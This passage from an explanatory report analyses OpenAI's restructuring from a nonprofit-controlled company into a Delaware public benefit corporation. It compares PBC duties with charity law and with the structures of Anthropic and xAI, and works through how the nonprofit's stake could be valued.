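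Encode cites the promise to assist a safer project and the power to cancel equity as examples of what would be lost in practice. It asks how a company that must seek returns for investors could legally stop competing with another company and start helping it. Encode was wrong that a PBC could never make the promise to assist. A PBC's directors may put its stated benefit ahead of profit in a particular decision, and the PBC that OpenAI created in 2025 did adopt the Charter. But the promise is less secure, as Encode said it would be. Not For Private Gain notes that it is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation and so does not legally bind the company.

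Encode's last and boldest premise is that control over the development of AGI is itself a charitable asset, and that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing it. Encode cites OpenAI's warning to investors that it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world" and Altman's statement that AGI would "get built exactly once". If both statements are true, a charity that sells its influence over AGI will not get another chance to shape it, and the money it receives may lose its value.

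Chan Loui had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier without assuming that money would lose its importance. In Chan Loui's view, the nonprofit mattered because it was inside the company doing the work, a position that was rare and hard to quantify. The April 2025 open letter compares the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

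In 2002 the charitable trust that controlled Hershey Foods, the chocolate maker, tried to sell its stake, and Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop it. According to the open letter, the court found even a control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for the power to direct a company, inadequate. The decision does not bind courts in Delaware or California. But the case against giving up control is stronger for OpenAI's nonprofit in one respect, because its charitable purpose concerns the technology OpenAI develops, while the Hershey trust's purpose was not making chocolate.

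Encode's conclusion still depends on OpenAI staying near the front of the field. Control of a laboratory that has fallen behind gives a charity little influence over AGI, and OpenAI had written in its Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. If OpenAI could raise enough money only by ending nonprofit control, its directors could argue that this control would eventually become worthless if the nonprofit kept it. Encode did not address this objection, but Not for Private Gain replies that OpenAI's lead is good for humanity only if OpenAI is a better steward than its rivals, and that the nonprofit's duty to the public was the main reason to think it was a better steward.

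In 2025 the attorneys general accepted a restructuring that reduced the nonprofit's control, but they insisted that the nonprofit appoint the PBC's directors and oversee its safety decisions. They did not let OpenAI give the nonprofit shares in place of those powers.

Two prominent computer scientists supported the brief in a press release from Encode (2024). Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said the board was giving up the ability to stop OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk, and therefore "its own reason for existing". His argument restates Encode's last premise in terms of the nonprofit's purpose. Russell also objected to the idea that "only" investors' profit-and-loss calculations should decide human existence. This goes beyond the brief, since a PBC's directors have to weigh other interests too.

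Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics that year, argued that OpenAI had made safety commitments and received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it abandon those commitments when they became inconvenient would send "a very bad message to other actors in the ecosystem". That argument holds even if the nonprofit's control was weak or AGI is far away, but it would also count against much smaller changes to the structure. Both scientists are authorities on AI and its risks, but not on what charity law permits.

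### Whether OpenAI's complaints required an end to control

OpenAI had complained that its board could not directly consider investors' interests and that the nonprofit could do little except control the for-profit.

OpenAI's complaint that the board could not "directly" consider investors' interests is accurate only because of the word "directly". Not for Private Gain explains that the board could already take investors' and employees' interests into account when doing so advanced the charitable purpose. For example, it could approve generous returns to attract the next round of funding, but it could not release a model it thought dangerous to satisfy investors who wanted their money back. OpenAI's founders had intended that restriction. Altman presented it to Congress as a safeguard in May 2023, telling senators that the nonprofit's main beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors".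 In December 2024, OpenAI described the same restriction as a defect without explaining what had changed.

If OpenAI was right that someone in the company should weigh investors' interests for their own sake, it could give that task to the PBC's directors and let the nonprofit choose them. OpenAI did this in 2025, except that the PBC's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security matters. At first, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board, so they could consider shareholders' interests as PBC directors but had to put the mission first as nonprofit directors.

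Investors could reasonably object that a board appointed by a charity would still favour the charity. OpenAI partly addressed this by letting shareholders remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. In September 2025, before completing the restructuring, OpenAI wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that a recapitalization with continued nonprofit control would let it raise the capital its mission required.

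This compromise weakened the mission's position. The organisers of the open letter warned in Tech Policy Press that the mission would play "a much weaker role" under the revised plan, even though the nonprofit would appoint every director. The power to appoint directors does not oblige them to put the mission first. OpenAI's complaint about investors was therefore a reason to change the duties of the people running the business, and perhaps to loosen the nonprofit's control, but not to end that control.

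The complaint that the nonprofit could do little besides control the company is weaker. Nothing in the structure prevented it from giving money away, and it made grants of about $10.3 million in 2020 and $2.6 million in 2023, according to tax filings cited in the open letter. These sums are small compared with the business it controlled, and OpenAI may have meant that the nonprofit lacked the cash and staff to do more. But the nonprofit could receive both without giving up its power over the company, and OpenAI did not explain why its control prevented this.

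By September 2026 the nonprofit had hired staff for grant-making and general operations while keeping its powers over the PBC, according to Not For Private Gain. The group found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive of its own.

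## What a public benefit corporation must do, and the comparison with Anthropic and xAI

In December 2024 OpenAI said that the company running its business would be a PBC, with OpenAI's mission as its stated public benefit. How much these assurances matter depends on eight short sections of Delaware law, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. A PBC is an ordinary Delaware company in everything those sections do not cover.

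### Three interests to balance

A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company. The statute defines a public benefit broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduced negative effect, on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Its examples include artistic, religious and technological effects, and OpenAI's mission easily qualifies.

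Under section 365, the directors must manage the company in a way that balances the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by its conduct, and the stated public benefit. The section does not rank these interests or assign them weights. A board can therefore heavily favour either profit or the public benefit and still comply, provided it has weighed the other interests.

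A charity's directors, by contrast, may count investors' returns only as a means to its purpose.

In December 2024, OpenAI accurately described the PBC duty as a requirement to balance the interests of shareholders, stakeholders and a public benefit. It later made a stronger claim, writing on its page about the structure it completed in 2025 that a PBC, unlike a conventional corporation, "is required to advance its stated mission". The statute does call a PBC a company "intended to produce" a public benefit, but it requires directors only to balance these interests. A board that gave up part of the mission for profit, after weighing the two, would have complied with the law.

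A company can accept stricter obligations in its certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general made OpenAI do this in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Encode's lawyer Tyler Whitmer, the certificate now gives the mission legal precedence over profit, which in practice applies to safety and security. OpenAI had offered no such commitment in December 2024.

The law also protects directors from challenges to the balance they strike. They owe no duty to any person based on that person's interest in the public benefit. OpenAI's mission names all of humanity as the beneficiary, but nobody could have sued as a beneficiary of the new company. Directors meet their duty to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Delaware's courts already review ordinary business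 decisions about as leniently, and the statute extends that leniency to trade-offs between profit and the public benefit.

Directors will also rarely owe damages for balancing competing interests badly. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. Under Section 365, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director has a conflict of interest or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, by contrast, directors with a financial stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The PBC could have kept that rule, but OpenAI did not say in December whether it would.

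The form does give directors some freedom they would lack in an ordinary company, most clearly when someone offers to buy it. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis says Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. The directors of a PBC could have considered the public's interest. That freedom would have been useful to OpenAI when Musk made an unsolicited bid for it in February 2025.

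Some lawyers think the PBC form makes a listed company easier to take over, because a bidder can tell shareholders that the company is neglecting profit (Reuters explainer in Cyprus Mail, *Why OpenAI plans transition to public benefit corporation*, 2025). The form can also help directors resist a bid, since they may lawfully refuse a high price, but the shareholders who wanted that price may then vote them out.

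### Reports, lawsuits and the way out

At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must give the objectives the board has set, the standards it has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and the board's own assessment of the results. The board doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless the company's certificate or bylaws require it.

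Charities in the United States file annual returns with the Internal Revenue Service, and the public can read them. The programmer Simon Willison used OpenAI's returns to trace changes in its mission. He could not do the same for Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, because it is a PBC and does not have to file such documents (Willison, 2026). Instead, he found copies of Anthropic's certificates, which Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware. In 2021, Anthropic's stated benefit was to develop AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In later versions, this became "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The change is slight, but a PBC can make it without explaining it to a regulator.

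Anthropic goes beyond the minimum by publishing its statement. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) has five headings, including "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" and "AI's benefits are shared by everyone". A company could report good work under headings this broad for many years without having to conclude that it had failed. Delaware law lets the board decide whether to attach strict tests to them.

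Only shareholders who together hold at least 2 percent of a PBC can sue to enforce its directors' duty to balance. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, so a 2 percent holding would have been worth $3.14 billion. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic sold stock to the public at $83 a share in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and at that price about 24,100 shares would be enough. An advocacy group with a rich donor could afford that, but it would still have to show that the directors' decision was uninformed, indefensible or affected by a conflict of interest.

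An attorney general can sue a charity without owning a stake in anything. After the 2025 restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI", and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" if needed. The sections on PBCs give an attorney general no comparable role. Ann Lipton, a professor of corporate law, told Reuters that the only reason to choose the form was "the declaration to the public", with no real enforcement power behind it.

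Lipton's verdict is fair for most PBCs, but OpenAI's would have had an unusual shareholder. With a "significant" stake, the nonprofit would almost certainly have held more than the 2 percent needed to sue the PBC's directors for failing to balance the required interests, and the attorneys general could have pressed it to do so. That would have been a weak substitute for nonprofit control, because a controlling board can stop a decision before it takes effect, while a shareholder has to persuade a court afterwards that no sensible director would have made it.

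A PBC can also give up that status without a regulator's consent. Delaware used to impose special voting rules on such changes, and Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), a copy of the statute's table of contents, lists a section on "votes required". The legislature has since replaced that section, and current law sets no special vote for leaving. The ordinary procedure for amending a certificate of incorporation therefore appears to apply, in which the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it.

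A charity has no such exit, because its existing assets stay dedicated to charity. The replacement section also bars a nonprofit corporation without shareholders from merging with a PBC, so OpenAI could not have merged its charity into the new company.

OpenAI promised to make its mission the PBC's public benefit, but whether it remained so would therefore have depended on shareholder votes. A nonprofit with a minority of ordinary shares could not have blocked a change alone.

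### A profitable model, delayed for six months

A hypothetical case shows where the two forms lead to different results. A company has finished a model that it expects to earn $2 billion in profit over the next six months. Its safety team has found signs that the model could help amateurs attack electricity grids, but cannot tell how serious the danger is and asks for six months to find out. A rival will probably release a similar model in the meantime.

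| | PBC | Charity that controls the business |
|---|---|---|
| What directors must do | Inform themselves, then balance profit, the people affected and the stated benefit | Inform themselves, then serve the charitable purpose |
| May they delay? | Yes | Yes, if they judge that delay serves the purpose |
| May they release? | Yes, even if they think delay would be better for the public | Only if they judge that release serves the purpose |
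| Who can sue over the decision? | Holders of 2 percent of the shares, or of $2 million worth if listed | The attorney general, and in rare cases a director or another party |
| Who can replace the directors? | The shareholders | At OpenAI's nonprofit, the directors themselves |

In many versions of this case, the legal form makes no difference. A charity's board may release the model early if it honestly believes that doing so is best for humanity, because the rival is less careful and the $2 billion would pay for safety research. Its duty is to pursue its purpose with care and loyalty, which does not always require the most cautious course. A PBC does not have to put profit first, and critics who suggest otherwise are mistaken. If its directors are convinced that the danger is grave, they may delay the release, and the law protects that decision even if the shareholders never recover any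 of the lost profit.

The law treats a PBC and a charity differently when the directors conclude that waiting to release the model would be better for the public but that $2 billion is too much to give up. A PBC's directors may release it, because they have considered the public's interest and decided that, this time, the shareholders' interest outweighs it. A charity's directors may count the $2 billion only for what it would do for the mission, and they have already concluded that waiting serves the mission better. If they released the model for the money anyway, their decision would be open to challenge under *Oberly v. Kirby*.

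This would be hard to prove in court. Directors seldom write down that they preferred money to the mission, and a board that released the model could say it had been thinking of the rival and the research budget. An attorney general would also have to learn of the decision in time. Jennings's review of the restructuring took more than a year, twice as long as the delay in this example. The charity's stricter duty would affect decisions mainly by ruling out one kind of argument in the boardroom, and only occasionally through a court case.

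Who elects the directors, shown in the last row of the table, may matter more than the legal duties. The statute shields a PBC's directors from lawsuits, but shareholders can still replace them. If directors give up $2 billion and the shareholders object, the shareholders can elect a board that will not do it again. Directors who want to keep their seats will know this before they vote. Under the December plan, investors and employees would probably have held most of the votes, so directors could have chosen safety only as long as those shareholders accepted it. This is why lawyers who advise companies on protecting a mission pay so much attention to who elects the directors, and Anthropic's founders came to the same view.

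### The argument from precedent

In the December post, OpenAI described the PBC as a structure "used by many others" and predicted that it would be able to raise capital on conventional terms "like others in this space". It added links to the first phrase but didn't name any companies in either place. Ten days later, Reuters published an explainer with a list of PBCs that began with Anthropic and xAI and also included the shoe company Allbirds, the funding platform Kickstarter and the clothing company Patagonia. Press reports had made the comparison with the two AI companies as early as June 2024, when Altman first raised the idea with shareholders. OpenAI itself named both in April 2025, and in May Altman called PBCs "the standard for-profit structure for other AGI labs" in a letter to employees.

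The argument is that Anthropic and xAI use this form and raise large sums with it, so OpenAI may use it too. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thought a PBC could not raise money, but it does not fully justify the December plan. Anthropic and xAI both began as businesses, and their founders chose a form for property that belonged to them and their investors, on which no donor or taxpayer had a prior claim. OpenAI was proposing to move a business out of the control of a charity, whose assets the law dedicates to a purpose. Similarly, the trustees of a charitable hospital could not justify making it private just by pointing out that other hospitals are privately owned.

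OpenAI's defenders could answer that the charity would receive shares of equal value and continue to serve its purpose. If so, the valuation and the charity's future work would justify the plan, and the rivals' choice of corporate form would add nothing to the case for it.

Calling the public benefit corporation "standard" was also an exaggeration, since Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. The two companies OpenAI named, Anthropic and xAI, are awkward examples for different reasons.

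### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), they believed that safety and commercial success go together, since a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. They also thought that outside laws and norms did not yet constrain AI developers as they do makers of other powerful technologies. They wanted a legal design that would commit the company to safety and still let investors profit, and becoming a Delaware PBC was the first step toward it.

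Anthropic did not think the PBC form was enough. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the form legally allows directors to balance the public's interests with shareholders', but does not make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders" or give them a reason to care about the public's interests. Anthropic therefore created a trust of five people with no financial stake in the company and gave it special shares with the power to elect some of the directors.

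The trust's power was to grow in stages. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a forum post that quotes the document, dates the final stage from 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determines that the company has raised $6 billion, whichever comes first. The trust would then choose three of five directors. So in December 2024 it had either just gained this majority or not yet gained it, and nobody had seen how the trustees would use it.

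Even so, the comparison is unfavourable to OpenAI's plan. Anthropic, which OpenAI would later cite as a precedent, had examined the PBC form alone, found it too weak for a developer of advanced AI, and added an outside body to choose directors with the mission in mind. OpenAI already had such a body in the nonprofit's board, and proposed to go without it. Not For Private Gain describes the December proposal as "a typical PBC" alongside an entirely separate philanthropic nonprofit.

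In a paper reported by Fortune (2026), the law professor Jesse Fried argues that guardians of a company's mission can harm both the investors and the mission. His main example is the dismissal of Altman in November 2023, after which Altman stayed and the directors and leading researchers who cared most about safety left. Fried adds that the people who run OpenAI now are no more constrained than the directors were in 2023. If this is right, a plain PBC might have been no worse than the alternatives. But one failed dismissal is weak evidence against guardians in general. A trust or nonprofit that used its power earlier and explained its decisions might do better.

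Anthropic's listing documents show how far its own design has moved since then. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, repeats the duty to balance almost word for word from the statute. It then sets out several classes of shares:

- The trust's Class T stock elects and removes directors who together make up a majority of the board. It has no economic value.
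- A single Class F share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
- Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which votes only on certain limited matters.
- Public investors buy Class A stock with one vote a share, and most strategic business partners hold Class N stock with none.

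The trust has its board majority only on paper. Ortutay explains that it directly elects just three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders' votes decide those elections. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Gadinis concludes that the trustees can hold Anthropic to its mission only up to a point, because they cannot direct the company's management and "may not be able to remove a majority" of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left.

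Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. For now, mostly the founders can. They may well use that power for safety, and they do not depend on public shareholders for their seats, so they would not face one of the pressures in the case of the delayed model. But this protection comes from an extra share with 50.1 percent of the votes, not from the PBC statute.

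### xAI's change of status

Musk's AI company, xAI, is an even weaker precedent. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business portal, shows that X.AI Corp. formed in the state as a for-profit corporation on 9 March 2023. Its status as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the form, became known later that year. Its purpose was to create a "material positive impact on society and the environment ...".

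Nevada requires more disclosure than Delaware. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, xAI had to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and publish a report on its public impact. The headline was wrong about OpenAI, which at the time was a capped-profit business under a charity. A year later, OpenAI pointed to others in its field, including xAI, as examples to follow.

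By then, xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation. Nevada's records show that it had ended that status by May 2024, at least seven months before OpenAI published its plan and a year before Altman's letter called the form standard. Reuters in January 2025 and Fortune in May 2025 still described xAI as one, so the mistake was common and OpenAI may not have known about the change. But OpenAI was in a lawsuit with xAI's owner at the time, and the records were public.

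Anthropic was therefore the only one of the two named rivals that was a PBC when OpenAI made its argument. Any money xAI raised after May 2024 was raised as an ordinary company, so it is not evidence of what investors will accept from a PBC. xAI's history is better evidence of how long benefit status lasts when nobody outside the company has a say in it, which in this case was about fourteen months at most. Nevada's rules differ from Delaware's, but an outsider who had relied on xAI's stated purpose would have been left with nothing to enforce, and probably would not have known for a year that the status had ended.

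### The form in practice

PBCs are common among small companies but rare on the stock market. Ortutay names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva as publicly traded examples, all far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Veeva is the closest to OpenAI's case in one respect, because it was already an established business when it converted in 2021. But Veeva had been a conventional company and took on a public purpose by converting, while OpenAI would have moved away from a stricter one.

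*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It finds that all three claim to serve humanity and that each has a different legal structure, but that all "ultimately move to the beat of the market". Lévesque argues that when the mission and financial interests conflict, financial interests prevail whatever the structure, because the cost of training and running models forces every company to keep raising money.

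Three companies that differ in many other ways are too few to isolate the effect of a legal form. But if the form had a strong effect, Anthropic should behave clearly differently from an ordinary corporation such as Alphabet, and Lévesque does not find that it does. This counts against OpenAI's suggestion that a PBC's duties would safeguard its mission. It is also a problem for OpenAI's critics, because Lévesque judges that the capped-profit company under nonprofit control yielded to pressure too.

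Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, is more inclined to wait. She told Ortutay that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly", for example if Chinese competitors with fewer restrictions tempt American companies to loosen theirs. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who compared OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee, rather than relying on each company's choice of corporate form.

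The precedent best supports OpenAI's argument about raising money. In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's duty to balance could lead some investors to discount its shares. Whatever discount they applied, Anthropic completed an offering worth about $93.5 billion five months later, so OpenAI was right that a PBC can raise capital on an enormous scale. But Anthropic's investors also accepted a trust that elects directors, and founders whose single share outvotes everyone else's, an arrangement Anthropic itself calls "novel". OpenAI's board could not have known this in December 2024, but the sale is hard to reconcile with the claim that investors at this scale need a structure with few peculiarities.

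## How the nonprofit's stake would be valued

OpenAI promised the nonprofit shares at a "fair valuation" but gave neither a figure nor a method. Its advisers would have to decide what percentage of an ordinary company the nonprofit's unusual set of rights was worth, and outsiders had very little information for estimating the result. In the autumn of 2024, Transformer reported that even valuation experts could not say whether the nonprofit should receive closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

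### What the advisers had to price

The nonprofit's capped stake was the easiest part to value. It had a fixed maximum, like the investors' interests, so advisers could compare it with what investors had paid for theirs. The comparison is imperfect because October 2024 investors expected their caps to be removed.

The residual interest was much harder to price, since it would pay nothing until everyone with a capped claim had received their maximum. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Chan Loui for 80,000 Hours in November 2024, had heard estimates of that threshold ranging from $200 billion to $1 trillion. Chan Loui wondered whether the nonprofit owned nothing, given how far the interest was from paying out.

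Such a right can be valuable even if it will probably never pay. Wiblin gave two extreme cases. If OpenAI were certain to make $200 billion, the nonprofit would get basically nothing. If it had a 99 percent chance of making nothing and a 1 percent chance of making $100 trillion, the nonprofit's claim would be worth about $1 trillion. The residual interest resembles a financial option. Its holder takes the gains above a threshold and bears none of the losses below it, so greater uncertainty about the company makes the interest more valuable.

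Chan Loui pointed out that investors would hardly have negotiated the caps away if they thought OpenAI would never reach them. According to Muppidi's *Who Will Own the New OpenAI, in One Chart*, the restructuring would give early backers such as Khosla Ventures and Microsoft ordinary shares with theoretically unlimited returns. Any return above their old caps would previously have gone to the nonprofit.

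Chan Loui also listed intellectual property among the things to value, but counting it separately risks paying the nonprofit for it twice. If the nonprofit's capped stake was a fair exchange for the assets it gave up in 2019, it had already been paid for its early research. In Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), a podcast transcript, Chan Loui described the most aggressive opposing argument, which is that everything the business later produced came from the nonprofit because it supplied the first money, the employees and the original technology. She said she did not know what should count as "charitable assets".

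Control was the most disputed item. Wiblin put the usual control premium at 20 to 40 percent. Lawyers disagreed about whether OpenAI had to pay one. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at the investment firm Hangar Management, told Transformer that the law did not require a payment for control separate from the nonprofit's share of the valuation. Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz thought the nonprofit had to receive compensation for everything of value it gave up. Chan Loui understood that the nonprofit's lawyers agreed with her in principle.

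Lawyers who agree on the percentage for a control premium can still arrive at very different sums, depending on whether they apply it to the nonprofit's stake or to the whole company. If the stake is worth $37.5 billion and the company $150 billion, a premium of 20 to 40 percent comes to $7.5 billion to $15 billion on the stake, or $30 billion to $60 billion on the whole company. The larger base is easier to defend at OpenAI. In an ordinary takeover, all the shareholders give up control together and share the premium, but OpenAI's nonprofit held all the control itself, so it had a good claim to the whole amount.

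Some people thought control was not for sale at any price, in which case no premium would be large enough.

### Independent advisers and their instructions

An adviser with no stake in the result may still produce a low figure, because the figure depends on what the client asks for. An adviser told to value only the nonprofit's "current economic interest", OpenAI's phrase in court, would leave out the value of the nonprofit's control of the company. An adviser could also value the company either as it stood, with its profit caps and charitable board, or as it would be without them, and the second value would probably be higher. Michael Labriola, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, told Transformer that ending the charity's control would significantly improve OpenAI's value to investors.

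Forecasts leave even more room for choice. The advisers would need to know how likely OpenAI was to make trillions of dollars in profit, and the people best placed to tell them ran the company. Many of them also owned interests in it and would gain from an estimate that made the nonprofit's claim on those distant profits look small. In the same months, they had reasons to give prospective investors a more hopeful forecast. Comparing a valuation's forecasts with those OpenAI showed investors would therefore be a useful check.

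A charity that sells to insiders should bargain at arm's length, with each side separately represented and seeking the best terms for itself. This was difficult at OpenAI. Altman ran the business, sat on the nonprofit's board and, according to Chan Loui, now wanted equity. She thought he could present his case to the board but should not join its discussion or vote. The bargaining would then fall to the directors with no financial interest in the business, who were part-time and had few staff. Chan Loui told Transformer that people commonly saw them as "friendly to Sam Altman". She was more hopeful on the podcast, where she said that friendliness need not prevent independent judgment.

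It also mattered whom the bankers represented. OpenAI had reportedly hired Goldman Sachs, and Microsoft had hired Morgan Stanley. But Chan Loui believed Goldman was representing OpenAI as a whole in its talks with Microsoft, which would give the bank no particular reason to help the nonprofit resist OpenAI's demands. The nonprofit had its own lawyers, and Chan Loui hoped it also had its own valuers, but did not know whether it did.

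This had improved by the time the restructuring closed. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that, according to press reports, the nonprofit had its own investment bankers. Jennings's decision not to object also depended on her own financial advisers finding the economic terms fair to the nonprofit. OpenAI had not promised separate bankers or a review by the attorney general's advisers in December 2024.

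Health insurers provide the closest precedent. When Blue Cross of California moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, the state intervened, and two foundations received more than $3 billion in stock, according to The Markup. Horwitz, who has studied such conversions, cautions that some of the resulting foundations are large but should have received a lot more. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen drew a lesson from Blue Cross about who should receive the compensation, which applies even if the advisers get the amount right. In Marketplace's *With OpenAI seeking profits, activist seeks payback to the public* (2025), he objected that OpenAI was proposing to compensate the public "basically by paying themselves", since the shares would go to a nonprofit with close ties to the company. He wanted the money to go to one or more independent foundations.

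### An invented example

The valuation depends heavily on a small chance of enormous success, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose capped claims total $200 billion, the nonprofit receives everything above that, and OpenAI will turn out to be worth $100 billion, $500 billion or $5 trillion. An optimistic adviser gives these outcomes chances of 80, 15 and 5 percent, which makes the nonprofit's expected share $285 billion. A cautious adviser gives them chances of 84, 15 and 1 percent, which makes it $93 billion.

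All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| | Low outcome | Middle outcome | High outcome | Expected value (optimistic) | Expected value (cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 100 | 500 | 5,000 | 405 | 209 |
| Holders of capped claims | 100 | 200 | 200 | 120 | 116 |
| Nonprofit's residual interest | 0 | 300 | 4,800 | 285 | 93 |
| A flat 25 percent stake instead | 25 | 125 | 1,250 | 101 | 52 |

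An expected value is the sum of the possible payouts, each multiplied by its chance of happening. For the optimist, the nonprofit's residual interest is worth 15 percent of $300 billion plus 5 percent of $4.8 trillion, or $285 billion, which is about 70 percent of the company's expected value. For the cautious adviser, it is worth $93 billion, or about 44 percent.

The two advisers differ by only four percentage points on the chance of the best outcome, but that difference changes the value of the nonprofit's interest by $192 billion and the value of the capped claims by only $4 billion. The nonprofit's directors therefore had more reason than anyone to examine the forecasts.

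A flat 25 percent stake would have an expected value of $101 billion by the optimist's estimate and $52 billion by the cautious adviser's. The exchange would lower the expected value of the nonprofit's stake by $184 billion or $41 billion, respectively. But in the most likely outcome, the nonprofit would hold $25 billion instead of nothing, and the flat stake is better whenever OpenAI ends up worth less than about $267 billion. A charity could reasonably accept a somewhat lower expected value for this protection, but giving up almost two-thirds of the expected value, as the optimist would calculate, seems too much.

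The result also depends on the size of the capped claims, which OpenAI has not disclosed. If they total $1 trillion instead of $200 billion, the optimist's estimate of the residual interest falls to $200 billion and the cautious adviser's falls to $40 billion, so the cautious adviser would recommend the flat stake. Someone who knows neither the caps nor the forecasts therefore cannot tell whether 25 percent is generous or far too low.

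This example leaves out discounting, which matters because the nonprofit would be paid last and money in the distant future is worth less than money today. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $4.8 trillion in fifteen years is worth about $1.15 trillion now. If the caps rose every year, as the press reported, delay would also have raised the threshold.

It also leaves out dilution. When a company sells new shares, existing holders own a smaller percentage of it, so a 25 percent stake would shrink. The old structure had a similar problem, because new investors with capped claims would also be paid before the nonprofit. At a cap of ten times the investment, each additional $10 billion raised could put another $100 billion in claims ahead of the nonprofit's.

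Finally, the example leaves out the value of the nonprofit's control. Any payment for control would come on top of the residual interest, so the example understates the nonprofit's position.

### Estimates before and after the announcement

In the autumn of 2024, the press reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit at least 25 percent of the new company. Transformer put the value of this stake at around $37.5 billion, a quarter of $150 billion. The reports did not explain how OpenAI had arrived at 25 percent.

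The best-known outside estimate was similar in size but covered only control. On 30 September 2024 Public Citizen (2024) wrote to Bonta that control was worth at least $30 billion, or 20 percent of OpenAI's reported valuation of $150 billion. The group took 20 percent from the low end of the usual range for control premiums. It argued for a higher figure because the new owners would gain more than a normal buyer by turning a business that did not exist to make profits into one that did. It also wanted OpenAI to pay separately for the lost profit caps, but did not estimate their value. A stake of $37.5 billion would therefore satisfy Public Citizen only if the residual interest was worth less than $7.5 billion. The group also proposed that California receive any AGI itself, or at least a free licence to it, rather than money.

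Chan Loui had heard a range of $37 billion to about $80 billion. The upper end assumes that the nonprofit was entitled to half of the October 2024 valuation, the most that its tax disclosure seemed to allow. The disclosure is weak evidence for an upper limit, because under the caps the nonprofit's share of profits was supposed to grow with OpenAI's success until it received everything. A single percentage can't describe such a right, and in the invented example the nonprofit's expected share could be as high as 70 percent.

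By January 2025 the reported stake had fallen to about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that this was 19 percent of OpenAI's last completed valuation and 9 percent of the $340 billion valuation at which the company was then trying to raise money.

In March 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander treated the valuation as a negotiation in *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, an Astral Codex Ten post written with help from someone who had studied the deal from outside. In his example, a new company offers its own shares in exchange for OpenAI. The shares have value because the new company will soon own OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI is worth $30 billion under its awkward structure and would be worth $100 billion without it. If the nonprofit accepts 40 percent of the new company, it exchanges a $30 billion asset for $40 billion in shares, and the other owners get the remaining $60 billion.

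The example still applies even though OpenAI said in May 2025 that its restructuring was "not a sale" but "a change of structure to something simpler", because the nonprofit would give up rights and other people would gain from the removal of those rights.

Alexander concluded that a fair price lies between OpenAI's value under nonprofit control and its value without that control. In his example, any share from 30 to 100 percent would leave the nonprofit no worse off. The 40 percent offer is in that range, but it would give the nonprofit only $10 billion of the $70 billion gain, even though the gain requires the nonprofit's consent. A valuation can establish the bottom of the range, but the final price depends on how hard the directors bargain. Alexander wrote that Altman had floated $40 billion, and that most observers thought this too low.

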